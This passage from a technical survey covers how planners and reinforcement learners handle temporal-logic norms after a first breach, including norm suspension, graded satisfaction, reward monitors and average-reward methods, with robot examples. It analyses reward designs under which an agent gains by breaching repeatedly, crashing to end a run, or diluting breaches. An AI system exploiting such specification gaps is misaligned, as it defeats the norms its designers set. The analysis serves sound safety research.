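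Accidents need an extra step. The agent chooses "keep" or "suspend" together with its action, before it knows the result. If it chooses "keep" for a trip around the ward and a wheel slips, the automaton goes into the sink. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore have the agent go back over its history at every step and decide again which past steps to count as suspended. Several product states p may be consistent with what has happened, depending on those choices. For each of them, the agent stores C(p), the lowest cost of past suspensions that would have led there. At time t it takes its current state to be the one that minimises

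C(p) + γᵗ⁺¹ Viol*(p),

where Viol*(p) is the expected future cost from value iteration. It leaves out the states that cannot reach an accepting group.

After the accident, the agent has two candidates: "in the ward, broken", with no past cost, and "in the ward, kept", with a past cost of γᵗw. The first can never lead to acceptance, so the agent adopts the second and treats the accident as a suspension of the norm. The norm applies again at the next step.

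Rechecking the history can also change the status of much earlier steps. Suppose the norm is the milder cleaning norm, □(dirty → ◇clean), and a room has been dirty for ten steps when the robot's battery dies. Until then the agent could treat the norm as kept, because it could still clean the room. Now the only candidate with an accepting future is one in which the agent has suspended the norm since the room became dirty, so it penalizes itself for those steps and all later ones. Value iteration, however, treats a "keep" that goes wrong as final, so it can overstate the penalty for a risky action.

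### The vacuum robot

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on their simulated vacuum robot in two rooms, with γ = 0.99. The robot's norms, with weights in parentheses, were to keep all rooms clean (1), not get damaged (200), not injure people or let them be injured (40,000), and not talk to people while they are speaking (5).

In the first scenario the robot has only the cleaning norm, which no policy can always keep. Each step with a dirty room adds a penalty of 1. Vacuuming uses 2 of the battery's 10 units per step. If the robot never recharges, its battery dies and the room stays dirty, for a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 from then on. Recharging takes it away from cleaning for six steps, which adds a penalty of only about 5.85 with the room dirty throughout. The robot therefore vacuums for as long as it can, docks, recharges and starts again.

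In the second scenario, the robot's room has a puddle that would damage the robot if vacuumed but evaporates within three steps. The penalty is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 for waiting and 200 for vacuuming, so the robot waits and meanwhile cleans up any messes in the other room. The penalty of 200 is for suspending a single step, although the robot would never regain the health it lost.

The third scenario replaces the puddle with broken glass, which damages the robot and injures the person whenever they enter the room. The person changes rooms with probability 0.125 at each step, so leaving the glass for even one step carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. The penalty for vacuuming it is 200, so the robot does so at once. The calculation weights the 40,000 by the probability of an injury. This fits an agent that can wait to see whether an injury occurs before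 deciding whether to suspend the norm, which it can do by going back over its history.

In the last scenario the robot can warn the person about the glass, but the person is on the phone. The robot needs one step to reach them, and with probability 0.8 they are still talking when it arrives. The penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The robot then leaves the glass and suspends the cleaning norm forever, which adds a penalty of 100. The total of 103.96 is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

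Kasenberg and Scheutz present these runs as a proof of concept. They chose the weights themselves and did not compare the method with any other, so the runs show only that the algorithm makes the intended trade-offs in four small scenarios.

### Distant wrongs and lasting duties

The robot leaves the glass on the floor forever only because of the discount factor. In that scenario the person makes no new messes, so vacuuming once would keep the rooms clean for good. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the total penalty for a permanently dirty floor from 100 to 1,000, and the robot would then do better to vacuum. The choice changes when γ is about 0.995, and the norms and their weights don't determine whether γ should be above or below that value.

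Discounting also gives distant harm little weight. At γ = 0.99, an injury 1,000 steps from now has a discounted penalty of 40,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.7, less than that of two steps of dirty floor today. Kasenberg and Scheutz discount so that the total penalty over an endless run stays finite, and they concede that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. They consider two alternatives. Planning for a fixed number of steps is similarly short-sighted. Minimising the average penalty per step weights all steps equally, but a breach that ends has no effect on an average over an infinite run. Under that criterion the robot would clean up the glass in the last scenario, since a permanent mess averages 1 per step and damage that happens once averages 0. But waiting for the puddle and vacuuming it would tie at 0, and so would injuring a person once and injuring nobody. Kasenberg and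 Scheutz suggest that a hybrid might work and leave it to future research.

Suspension works well for the ward rule because each forbidden step is a separate breach with its own penalty. It works less well for duties that last over time. Under the isolation rule, a robot that has been in the isolation room must stay out of every ward until disinfection. The automaton moves from "free" to "bound" when the robot visits the isolation room. If a weightier norm then requires the robot to spend twenty steps in the wards, the robot could suspend the isolation rule on each of those steps, for a total penalty of nearly 20w. But it could instead suspend the rule once, on the step when it is in the isolation room. The automaton then stays in "free", and the robot can spend any number of steps in the wards for a single penalty of w. The agent can even make this choice afterwards, when it goes back over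 its history. For this rule, later breaches again add no penalty after the first, as happened with a single fine under the ward rule. Erasing steps has the same effect, since the lowest-penalty way to make the trace satisfy the rule is to erase the visit to the isolation room.

Suspending a norm also does not help when the norm requires a goal the agent cannot reach. If the norm is ◇p and p never comes true, the automaton stays in its non-accepting initial state whether the agent keeps or suspends the norm. No run is then accepting, so every product state gets the same maximum cost, even if the agent could keep other norms. Weighted skipping by substitution would instead penalize the robot for the missed goal and still rank the rest of its behaviour.

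### The need for a known world

The computation grows exponentially with the number of norms. Ten norms with two states each multiply the number of states by 1,024, and the choice to keep or suspend each norm multiplies the number of actions by 1,024 as well. A small world with 1,000 states and 5 actions therefore goes from 5,000 state-action pairs to more than 5 billion. Kasenberg and Scheutz propose looking for heuristics that select the norms likely to matter in a given situation. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues avoid building automata, but their method handles only safety rules that relate one step to the next, in a world without chance.

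The method also assumes that the agent knows the probability of every result of every action. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it rarely does in practice, and leave unknown probabilities to later work. A learning agent without a model would lack two things that suspension depends on.

One is the list of product states from which no accepting run is possible. A designer could mark the automaton's rejecting sink in advance, because it can be identified from the automaton alone. But the danger of an empty battery appears only in the environment's transitions, and a learner would have to run its battery flat to discover it. Without the list, a learner given only the two choices and their costs would find that "suspend" always has a cost, while "keep" has zero cost. It would therefore never suspend a norm, and its first breach would put the automaton in the sink.

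The other is the expected future cost Viol*(p), which the agent needs to choose among possible interpretations of its past. A learner has at best a rough estimate of this value, and the estimate is least accurate for states it has rarely visited, such as those just after an accident. Later work on learning agents does use suspension for maintenance obligations, but combines it with a different way of handling the violation.

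## Degrees of satisfaction instead of kept or broken, 2015 to 2025

Suspension still classifies a run as either keeping or breaking the norm, and it penalizes the agent for the steps left out. From 2015, other researchers changed the classification so that a run can satisfy a formula to a degree. Such a grade can rank two runs that both break the norm, so it might give an agent a reason to behave well after a breach. This depends on whether a second breach lowers the grade.

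### Distance to an accepting state

A robot that has to check every office in a building cannot finish if one door is locked, but it should still check the others. *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2015) presents a planner for this situation. Like Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska's method, it handles only co-safe formulas, which are those a finite trace can satisfy.

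The planner assigns each automaton state q a distance d(q):

- d(q) = 0 if q is accepting.
- d(q) = min [d(q′) + 1/n(q, q′)], over the next states q′, if q is not accepting but an accepting state is still reachable.
- d(q) = |Q|, the number of states in the automaton, if no accepting state is reachable.

Here n(q, q′) is the number of label combinations that move the automaton from q to q′. A transition with many such combinations counts as short, on the assumption that the robot can cause it more easily. The progress on a transition is max(0, d(q) − d(q′)), or 0 if the automaton could later return from q′ to q. The zero prevents the robot from collecting the same progress twice by looping.

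Suppose the delivery robot must visit the pharmacy and the linen store, and must stay out of the ward until it has visited each of them: (¬ward U pharmacy) ∧ (¬ward U linen). The automaton has five states. The distance is 0.5 at the start, 0.25 after one visit, 0 after both, and 5 in the rejecting sink. (The 0.5 comes from labels that put the robot in both rooms at once. The distance depends only on the formula, so it ignores the map.)

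If the robot enters the ward after visiting only the pharmacy, it keeps the 0.25 it has earned. Entering the sink subtracts nothing, because negative progress counts as 0. Every later step has progress 5 − 5 = 0, whether the robot goes on to the linen store, parks, or drives back into the ward. Lacerda and colleagues delete the actions from states where no further progress is possible, so the plan stops there.

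They tested the planner on a map of an office building. The robot had to visit three rooms and avoid a spot where it would block a fire exit. Each door was open with probability 0.9, and on one direct route the robot could end up at the fire exit by mistake with probability 0.2. The planner first maximises the probability of success, then maximises expected progress, and finally minimises expected time, so the robot took a detour around the risky route. It succeeded with probability 0.729, which is the probability that all three doors are open. When a door was closed, the robot went on to the nearest room it had not visited.

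The measure of progress helps when a door is closed, because the automaton is still in a live state, as it was when the vacuum robot's battery was empty. If the robot blocks the fire exit before it has finished, however, the automaton enters its sink. The measure then doesn't help, and the robot has no reason to check the remaining rooms.

### Five degrees of "always"

Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, graded a formula by how often a run satisfies it. Their logic has the same formulas as LTL but five truth values. The value of "always p" is four bits, the ordinary truth values of □p, ◇□p, □◇p and ◇p.

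| Value of "always p" | When p holds on an endless run |
|---|---|
| 1111 | at every step |
| 0111 | at all but finitely many steps |
| 0011 | at infinitely many steps, while failing at infinitely many |
| 0001 | at finitely many steps, but at least one |
| 0000 | at no step |

For the ward rule, p is quiet → ¬ward, which is true at every daytime step. An endless run therefore never scores below 0011, which leaves three possible degrees: no breaches, finitely many, and infinitely many.

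After one step into the ward at 22:01, the robot can no longer achieve 1111. It can still achieve 0111 if its breaches eventually stop, but gets 0011 if they never do. An agent that maximises the degree therefore has a long-run reason to return to the norm, which the all-or-nothing objective did not provide. But a run scores 0111 whether it has one breach or ten thousand, so any finite number of further breaches leaves the degree unchanged. On any given night, the robot can cross the ward again and still achieve 0111 by stopping later. If it reasons this way every night, it ends up with 0011. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner had the same kind of postponement problem with a required visit to the pharmacy.

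Tabuada and Neider accepted this limit deliberately because they wanted a logic that required only an LTL formula from the designer. They argue that formulas built from "always" and "eventually" cannot distinguish one positive finite number of breaches from another. The value of such a formula does not depend on how many times in a row a label repeats. If the order of steps does not matter either, we can move all the breaches into one block at the start of the run, and the value is then the same whether the block contains one breach or ten thousand.

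Robust LTL is better suited to its intended purpose, repairing specifications of the form A → G. The implication has the value 1111 only if the guarantee's degree is at least as high as the assumption's. In Bloem and colleagues' example of the two clients, a single simultaneous request leaves the assumption at degree 0111 and Lily's controller leaves the guarantee at 0011 or below, so a synthesis program that requires the implication to have the value 1111 would reject that controller. Bloem and colleagues' method can bound the number of system errors, whereas robust LTL requires only that the number be finite. However, robust LTL doesn't require the designer to supply error functions.

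A learning agent also needs a reward during the run. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) presents monitors that read a run step by step and report each of the four bits as 0, 1 or "?". In one example, a drone must stay stable for its whole mission but is unstable during take-off. An ordinary monitor reports a violation and never changes its report. The robust monitor reports a partial violation and, once the drone is stable, a partial satisfaction too.

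However, no finite part of a run determines whether p will eventually hold for good, or even whether it will hold infinitely often, so the two middle bits for "always p" stay "?" forever. For the ward rule, the monitor outputs ???1 while the robot has kept the norm and 0??1 from the first breach onward, whatever the robot does next. A reward computed from this output is constant after the breach, so it gives the robot no further incentive to comply, just as with the two-state automaton.

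### Registers and the running minimum

In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) graded the facts themselves, using quantitative LTLf, in which each fact has a value between 0 and 1. For a robot that should stay a metre away from patients, the value of the fact *clear* could be its distance from them in metres, capped at 1. "Not" turns a value v into 1 − v, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always φ" joins φ at every step with "and", so its value is the minimum of φ over the run. "Eventually φ" takes the maximum.

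Adalat and Belardinelli translate each formula into a monitor, a finite-state machine with registers that store numbers. For "always φ", the main register starts at 1, and after each step the monitor replaces the register's value m with min(m, φ). One number is enough to track the minimum, because the next minimum depends only on the lowest value so far and the newest value. The reward at each step is the register's value times a weight.

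Here is an invented sequence for "always *clear*" with a weight of 10:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *clear* | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| register | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| reward | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

At step 3 the robot passes 60 cm from a patient, which lowers the reward by 4 at that step and at every later one. At step 5 it passes another patient at 70 cm and receives 6, the same as if it had stayed a full metre away. It could pass patients at 60 cm for the rest of its shift without reducing its reward further. Only a closer pass, such as the one at step 7, lowers the reward again. Once the robot has touched a patient, the register contains 0 and nothing can lower it further, so the monitor is in the equivalent of a rejecting sink. Under a norm with yes-or-no facts, such as the ward rule, the first breach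 has this effect.

Adalat and Belardinelli also leave a gap in how the monitor connects to the learner, because their product state combines the environment state with the monitor's state but omits the register contents. Two robots in the same product state, one with 1 in its register and the other with 0.6, can then get different rewards for the same step. Their theorem that a policy on these product states is sufficient holds only if the state includes the register contents. Adding them would repair the theorem, but the agent could then learn that 70 cm brings no further penalty after 60 cm.

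The same logic can also express a penalty for every breach. On a finite run, "always eventually φ" has the value of φ at the last step, and the monitor treats the current step as the last. A negative weight on □◇(quiet ∧ ward) therefore penalises each step in the ward during quiet hours and no other step. Adalat and Belardinelli use a formula of this form in a taxi simulation, where every collision with a wall incurs a penalty of 50.

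### Minimum, sum and average

Roboticists had already debated the use of the minimum in signal temporal logic (STL), a logic for describing how continuous quantities such as distance and speed should behave over time. A run's robustness is the margin by which it satisfies or violates a formula. The standard definition takes the smallest margin among the conditions joined by "and", and the smallest margin over time for "always". *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states the main advantage of this definition, which is that positive robustness implies the run satisfies the formula and negative robustness implies it violates it. A plain average of margins lacks this property, since margins of 3, 3 and −1 metres average about 1.7 even though the robot broke the rule at the last step.

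The disadvantage is that the worst value hides all the others, which Varnai and Dimarogonas called the shadowing problem in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020). Their proposed test, shadow-lifting, requires that when all the parts of a conjunction have the same non-zero value, a small increase in any one of them increases the value of the whole. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) notes that every differentiable logic that defines "and" by a minimum or maximum fails this test. Varnai and Dimarogonas were concerned with agents whose reward doesn't change when they improve at one part of a task. The reward may also stay the same when an agent gets worse at one part, which is why passing at 70 cm did not lower it.

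Tabuada and Neider defend defining "and" as the minimum of their five degrees. If a run breaks each of two rules finitely often, it also breaks their conjunction finitely often, so all three should have the value 0111. Any other standard definition of "and" would sometimes give the conjunction a lower value than either part. This is a good reason for degrees like theirs, but a weaker one when the values should reflect how much an agent has done wrong, since two breaches are worse than one. Tabuada and Neider acknowledge that another "and" is preferable where the number of broken rules matters.

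The three ways of combining steps differ most clearly on long runs. Suppose the robot passes one patient at 60 cm on one run of 100 steps, and on another it also passes nine patients at 70 cm. The shortfall of a step is 1 minus its value.

| Method | One pass at 60 cm | The same, plus nine at 70 cm | Loss for each extra pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum value | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sum of shortfalls | 0.4 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
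| Average value | 0.996 | 0.969 | 0.003 |

With a sum, each breach adds its own shortfall regardless of earlier breaches. Reyes Castro and colleagues used such a sum as their level of unsafety. But small shortfalls add up, so forty passes at 99 cm count the same as one at 60 cm. A designer who thinks no number of slight intrusions equals a dangerous one will prefer the minimum, or give large shortfalls extra weight before adding them.

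The average lies between the two, but the robot can dilute a breach by prolonging its run. Each extra pass lowers the average by 0.003 on a run of 100 steps and by only 0.0003 on a run of 1,000. On an endless run, the average ignores any finite number of breaches, as robust LTL does.

*Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) added averaged versions of "until", "always" and "eventually" to STL. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) list averaging and accumulating measures, along with others that combine the size of a violation with its duration, and add their own measure that accounts for both. They also observe that planners that search by comparing path costs need costs that can be split into steps, and that STL robustness cannot be split this way. A sum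 meets this requirement, and reinforcement learning also works with sums of rewards.

### Twelve environments and a score at the last step

Adalat and Belardinelli compared rewards from their quantitative monitors with rewards from Boolean monitors and from the environments' own hand-written reward functions. They used twelve standard simulations. In the six grid worlds, the agent stored its Q-values in a table and trained for 2,000 episodes of at most 100 steps, and they repeated the training 500 times. In the six control problems, the agent used a neural network and trained for 500,000 steps (a million in one case), and they repeated the training 10 times.

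Their main measure is task completion, a score between 0 and 1 that a separate function computes at the last step of each episode and that the agent never sees. They averaged it over all the training episodes. These are some of the results:

| Environment | Hand-written reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing a jointed arm up) | 99.07% | 4.84% | 94.77% |
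| Pendulum (hold a pendulum upright) | 74.39% | 45.03% | 72.11% |
| Frozen Lake (cross ice without falling in) | 58.86% | 62.16% | 58.96% |
| Sokoban (reach a goal without trapping a box) | 50.23% | 52.00% | 53.15% |
| Conveyor Belt (save a vase from falling) | 60.96% | 27.1% | 28.70% |

The quantitative monitor scored higher than the Boolean one in eleven of the twelve environments. The exception was Frozen Lake, where both monitors used the same yes-or-no facts. The quantitative monitor scored higher than both alternatives only in Sokoban and Mountain Car. Its largest gains over the Boolean monitor came in control problems, where a Boolean monitor gives the agent hardly any reward until it has almost succeeded. These results are good evidence that graded rewards help an agent learn a task.

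None of the experiments measured whether an agent keeps a norm after breaking it. In Cliff Walking and Island Navigation, the episode ends when the agent falls off the cliff or enters the water. In Conveyor Belt, the episode continues after the vase breaks, but the vase can break only once. The taxi can hit walls repeatedly, but its task completion depends only on picking up and delivering the passenger, so an agent that hit a wall once could get the same score as one that kept hitting walls.

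### A penalty for the rest of the run

This system treats safety formulas separately. Adalat and Belardinelli identify them by their form, as formulas that contain no "until" or "eventually" once rewritten so that every "not" applies to a single fact. When the value of a safety formula falls to "false", the monitor emits a fixed reward ζ, which is zero or negative, at every remaining step. This reward replaces the rewards from all the other formulas, so after a single violation the agent can no longer earn anything from them.

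Their reason is that an agent "should not be able to recover to a positive return after an unsafe act", and they give the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. The veto has important advantages. Unlike a single fine, it does not depend on an estimate of what the car might earn afterwards, because the car loses all its later rewards, however large. It also suits irreversible harm, which later good driving cannot undo.

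But the veto has the same flaw as the suggestion in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* to set all rewards to zero after a violation. Every action then earns ζ, so the car gains nothing by stopping at the next red light, avoiding a pedestrian or reaching its destination. If ζ is negative and a crash would end the run, crashing even gives the car a higher return than driving on. With ζ = −1 and γ = 0.9, driving on forever is worth −10, while ending the run at the next step is worth −1.

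A designer can avoid this and still require that the car should not recover. That requirement concerns the total return, whereas the incentive after a breach depends on the differences between the agent's next options. The designer can therefore combine a large extra penalty for the first breach with a smaller penalty for each later one. Suppose a trip around the ward is worth 5 to the delivery robot and a trip through it 8, with γ = 0.9 per trip. Going through the ward on every trip is worth 8 / (1 − 0.9) = 80, so an extra penalty of 81 exceeds anything the robot can earn from the breach onward. The table gives returns counted from the robot's first trip through the ward. A robot that never goes through it gets 50.

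| Scheme | Crosses once, then goes round | Crosses on every trip |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward of −1 per trip after the breach | −10 | −10 |
| Surcharge of 81 for the first breach only | −28 | −1 |
| Surcharge of 81, then 4 for each later breach | −28 | −37 |

All three schemes deter the first breach and keep the return from the breach onward below zero. Only the last one gives the robot a reason to go round the ward afterwards. The surcharge does not affect that choice, because the robot has already incurred it.

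The surcharge can also meet the stated aim more fully than the veto. Under the veto with ζ = 0, a car that earned 50 before the red light keeps all of it, and its total return stays positive. A designer can raise the surcharge to cancel those earlier earnings too, without changing how the car ranks its options afterwards.

To apply the smaller penalty, the monitor must detect each later violation, which it cannot do from the automaton's state alone while the automaton stays in its sink state.

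## Model-free learning and the episode that ends at the breach, 2018 to 2022

Unlike Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, a model-free learner has no model of the world and estimates its action values directly from experience. In Q-learning, the most widely used method of this kind, the agent corrects one value after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + μ[R(s, a) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where s′ is the state it has just reached and μ is a step size between 0 and 1. The update contains no transition probabilities. However, the agent learns the value of an action in a state only by trying it there, so it learns nothing about states that it never enters in training.

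### Rewards for accepting sets

In *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening presented what they describe as the first model-free algorithm for training an agent to satisfy an LTL formula. The agent runs the formula's automaton alongside the environment one step at a time, so nobody has to build the product of the two beforehand. In their examples, the method needed about a tenth as many iterations as existing approaches.

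They use a Büchi automaton, which accepts an endless run if the run visits accepting states infinitely often. Some formulas need several sets of accepting states. If the robot must keep returning to both the pharmacy and the linen store (□◇pharmacy ∧ □◇linen), each place has its own set, and the run must visit both sets infinitely often. In their 2020 paper on cautious learning, Hasanbeig and colleagues reward the agent only for reaching an accepting set that it still has to visit. The agent keeps a list of these sets, removes each one after visiting it, and restores the full list once it has visited them all. The robot therefore cannot collect rewards by staying in the pharmacy.

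The 2020 paper also defines a non-accepting sink component. This is a group of automaton states that

- is strongly connected, so that the automaton can get from any state in the group to any other,
- does not include all the accepting sets, and
- is not part of a larger strongly connected group.

The formula can still be satisfiable when these three conditions hold, contrary to Hasanbeig and colleagues' remark. The automaton for ◇disinfected stays in its initial state until disinfection occurs. That state alone meets all three conditions, although the robot can still satisfy the formula. The definition needs a fourth condition, that no transition leads out of the group. It then generalises the rejecting sink, and the state "broken" in the ward automaton is a one-state example.

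In such a component, at least one accepting set is permanently out of reach, so the list can restart at most once. The agent can collect at most a few more rewards, and after that every reward is zero. For the ward rule, the only accepting set consists of "kept", so the rewards stop at the first breach.

Hasanbeig and colleagues also claim that their method produces "reasonable" policies when no policy can satisfy the formula. The 2020 reward rule limits this claim. If the linen store is permanently locked, the robot still receives a reward for its first visit to the pharmacy. After that, only the linen store remains on the list, so further visits to the pharmacy earn nothing, even though the automaton is in a live state.

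### A bolt trained in a simulator

The original restraining bolt, which adds a reward whenever the run so far satisfies a formula, also works with a model-free learner. De Giacomo and colleagues give the agent only the additional rewards and the current states of the automata. In one of their examples, a robot waiter at a cocktail party learns, without the bolt, to bring one item to any person by the shortest path. The bolt requires it to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and to serve no alcohol to minors. The bolt's own sensors identify the guests and their ages, which the robot cannot perceive.

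De Giacomo and colleagues train the agent in a simulator and then run the policy in the real world. The simulator starts a new episode when the automaton reaches a state that satisfies the formula, when it reaches a failure state from which the agent can no longer satisfy any formula, or when the agent has taken a fixed number of actions. Restarting at a failure state saves time because the agent can earn no more rewards from the formulas. The method worked on the tasks they set. In the video game Breakout, for example, an agent that could move and fire learned to clear a 4-by-6 wall of bricks from left to right in a five-minute training run.

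A real party doesn't restart after the robot gives a child a glass of wine. There may be other children there, and the robot has never had to choose an action in the automaton state it is now in.

### Flat reward and missing data

An agent may disregard a norm after a breach because the norm then gives it the same reward whatever it does. It may also disregard the norm because training stopped at the breach, so it never learned the value of actions taken afterwards. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the other.

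Suppose again that a trip around the ward is worth 5 to the delivery robot and a trip through it is worth 8, with γ = 0.9 per trip. The automaton stays in "broken" after the first breach, and all action values start at 0. The table shows the values the robot has learned for its next trip when the automaton is in "broken".

| Norm reward after the first breach | Training ends at the breach | Training continues |
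|---|---|---|
| −4 on every trip, by either route | ward 0, way round 0 | ward 40, way round 37 |
| −4 only on trips through the ward | ward 0, way round 0 | ward 49, way round 50 |

The robot learns to go round the ward only when the designer both extends the training and changes the reward. If the designer only extends the training, the robot learns that crossing the ward is better by 3 and does so on purpose every time. When only the reward changes, the robot never experiences the new penalty, and its choice depends on which action the program lists first.

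A neural network has the same problem. Suppose one of its inputs is 1 when the ward automaton is in the state "broken" and 0 otherwise. If every training episode ends at the breach, this input is 0 whenever the network learns, and ordinary gradient training never changes the weights attached to it. After a breach in the hospital, the input becomes 1, and these weights, still at their random initial values, affect every action value.

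The resets also keep the failure out of the training record. Every episode in the simulator starts in "kept", so with the same 5% accident rate as before, the record shows the robot entering the ward on 5 trips in 100. In the hospital, the automaton stays in "broken" after the first accident. If the untrained values favour the way round, the robot still enters the ward on about 5 of its first 100 trips. If they favour the ward, it enters on about 81, as it does under a flat reward. The training record is the same in both cases, so a tester can only tell them apart by letting the robot carry on after a breach.

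### Learning in a single life

In many settings, the agent cannot restart even in training. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, in *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2022), studied agents that learn in one uninterrupted run. "Omega-regular" describes any condition on endless runs that a Büchi automaton can express, which includes all of LTL. Their agents maximise the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. Raising the discount factor close to 1 would give later rewards more weight in a discounted sum, but it also makes learning slow and unstable.

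Their learning algorithm, Differential Q-learning, subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward before it updates Q. It is guaranteed to converge only if the environment is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from early mistakes. The product states must also be reachable from one another, and they are not if the automaton has a sink, because the agent cannot get from "broken" back to "kept".

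Kazemi and colleagues therefore restrict the method to absolute liveness specifications. A formula is in this class if some trace satisfies it and prepending any finite sequence of steps to a satisfying trace gives another satisfying trace. For an LTL formula φ, this means φ is satisfiable and equivalent to ◇φ. No finite run can falsify such a formula, because the agent can always continue with a trace that satisfies it.

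| Norm | Formula | Absolute liveness? |
|---|---|---|
| Never be in the ward during quiet hours | □(quiet → ¬ward) | no |
| Pay every invoice before its deadline | □(invoice → (pay R ¬overdue)) | no |
| Keep returning to the pharmacy | □◇pharmacy | yes |
| Get disinfected at some point | ◇disinfected | yes |
| From some point on, stay out of the ward during quiet hours | ◇□(quiet → ¬ward) | yes |

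The ward rule fails the test because adding one step in the ward at 23:00 to the start of a fully compliant run makes the formula false. Every norm of the form "never do X" fails for the same reason if the agent could do X. The punctual, maintenance and achievement obligations described earlier also fail, since a finite run can violate each of them.

### Resetting the automaton while the world goes on

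In Kazemi and colleagues' construction, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every accepting transition and 0 for every other transition. It also has an extra action that returns the automaton to its initial state for a negative reward c. This action does not change the environment, so a robot that takes it in the middle of the ward stays where it is. The product is then communicating whenever the environment is, because the agent can travel back to the environment's starting state, reset the automaton, and from there reach every other product state.

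The penalty c for resetting must be negative enough to stop the agent from resetting for ever. If a policy resets on a share p of its steps, its average reward is at most pc + (1 − p). Let p_min be a lower bound on this share for all the policies under consideration that never stop resetting. If c is below −1/p_min, then pc is below −1, so any such policy averages less than −p. A policy that resets only finitely often does better, because it averages at least 0. If the formula can be satisfied, the part of the run after the last reset satisfies it under the best policy. The whole run then satisfies it too, because the formula is an absolute liveness specification. The designer cannot calculate p_min without knowing the environment, so in practice they have to find c by trial and error.

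Kazemi and colleagues tested the method on ten problems with between 4 and 2,592 environment states. For each problem and method, they drew 200 random combinations of learning settings and trained each for 10 million steps without resetting the environment. On many problems, two earlier methods based on discounted rewards failed with all 200 combinations. On every problem, the new method learned a policy that satisfied the formula with probability 1 under at least one combination. It can work without resets, but a designer may have to search for the right settings.

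When Kazemi and colleagues allowed the earlier methods to reset the environment and tuned every method by hand, training times were similar overall. The new method was the fastest of the three on three problems and the slowest on three others. It took 1 second on a small frozen-lake grid, where the others took 10 and 20, but 16 seconds on "doublegrid", where the others took about 3. Kazemi and colleagues measured whether the final policy satisfied the formula, but did not measure how many breaches the agent committed while it was learning.

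### Rewriting "never" as "eventually always"

A designer can bring the ward rule into the class by weakening it to ◇□(quiet → ¬ward), which requires the robot to stay out of the ward at night from some point on. A robot that crosses the ward every night for ten years and then stops for good satisfies this formula. The hospital could never prove a violation, because no finite record contains one. Tabuada and Neider's logic similarly gives one breach and ten thousand breaches the same degree. The weakening matters more for serious harms, since it would turn "never injure a patient" into a rule that allows any number of injuries as long as they eventually stop.

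The training method can produce better behaviour than the formula requires. The automaton for the weakened rule has three states, here called "uncommitted", "committed" and "failed". The agent chooses when to move from "uncommitted" to "committed", where it receives a reward of 1 for every step on which it obeys. A breach then moves it to "failed", and it must incur the penalty c to start again. Any finite number of these penalties does not change the average reward over an endless run. However, Differential Q-learning values each action by how much the agent gains or loses relative to that average, so even a single breach lowers the value of the action that causes it. In a world without recurring accidents, the robot should therefore learn to commit early and keep to the rule.

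Recurring accidents remove this advantage. Suppose each trip is one step and 5% of trips end in the ward by accident. A committed robot makes about 19 good trips between accidents, earning 1 on each, and then receives the penalty c. If c is below −19, committing is worse than never committing, which earns 0. The theorem requires a c below about −22 here, because a robot that keeps recommitting resets on roughly one step in 22. With such a c, the robot does best by never committing, and it then gets no penalty for crossing the ward. This does not contradict the theorem, since no policy can satisfy even the weakened rule in this world. A milder penalty, such as −4, would keep the incentive to obey, although the theorem does not cover it.

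The assumption of a communicating environment also rules out irreversible harm. The vacuum robot's world is not communicating because the robot cannot recover from an empty battery. The same is true of any world in which the agent can permanently injure someone.

### How far later work widens the class

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves that every omega-regular objective, including "always" norms, has a translation to average reward if the reward can depend on a finite memory. In its example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. A reward that depends only on the car's present move cannot express this, because over an endless run the average is the same for one visit as for none. A reward machine, an automaton that also assigns rewards, can record whether the car has visited never, once or more than once.

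This translation covers the ward rule, but it also reintroduces the sink. The simpler version of the construction assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible, and it gives a reward of 1 in certain good product states and 0 elsewhere. Once the robot breaches the ward rule, it can no longer reach a good state, so every policy earns an average reward of 0. Kazemi and colleagues point out in their later paper that the method also relies on episodes.

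*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) extends the 2022 method to more environments but not to more norms. The environment may now be weakly communicating, so it can also contain states that the agent is bound to leave behind, such as the room where someone first unpacks the robot. The norm must be a fairness specification, which means that adding or removing any finite beginning does not change its truth. The weakened ward rule qualifies, but ◇disinfected does not, because the part we remove might contain the only disinfection. The vacuum robot's world is still not weakly communicating, since the robot can avoid an empty battery forever by recharging but cannot recover from one.

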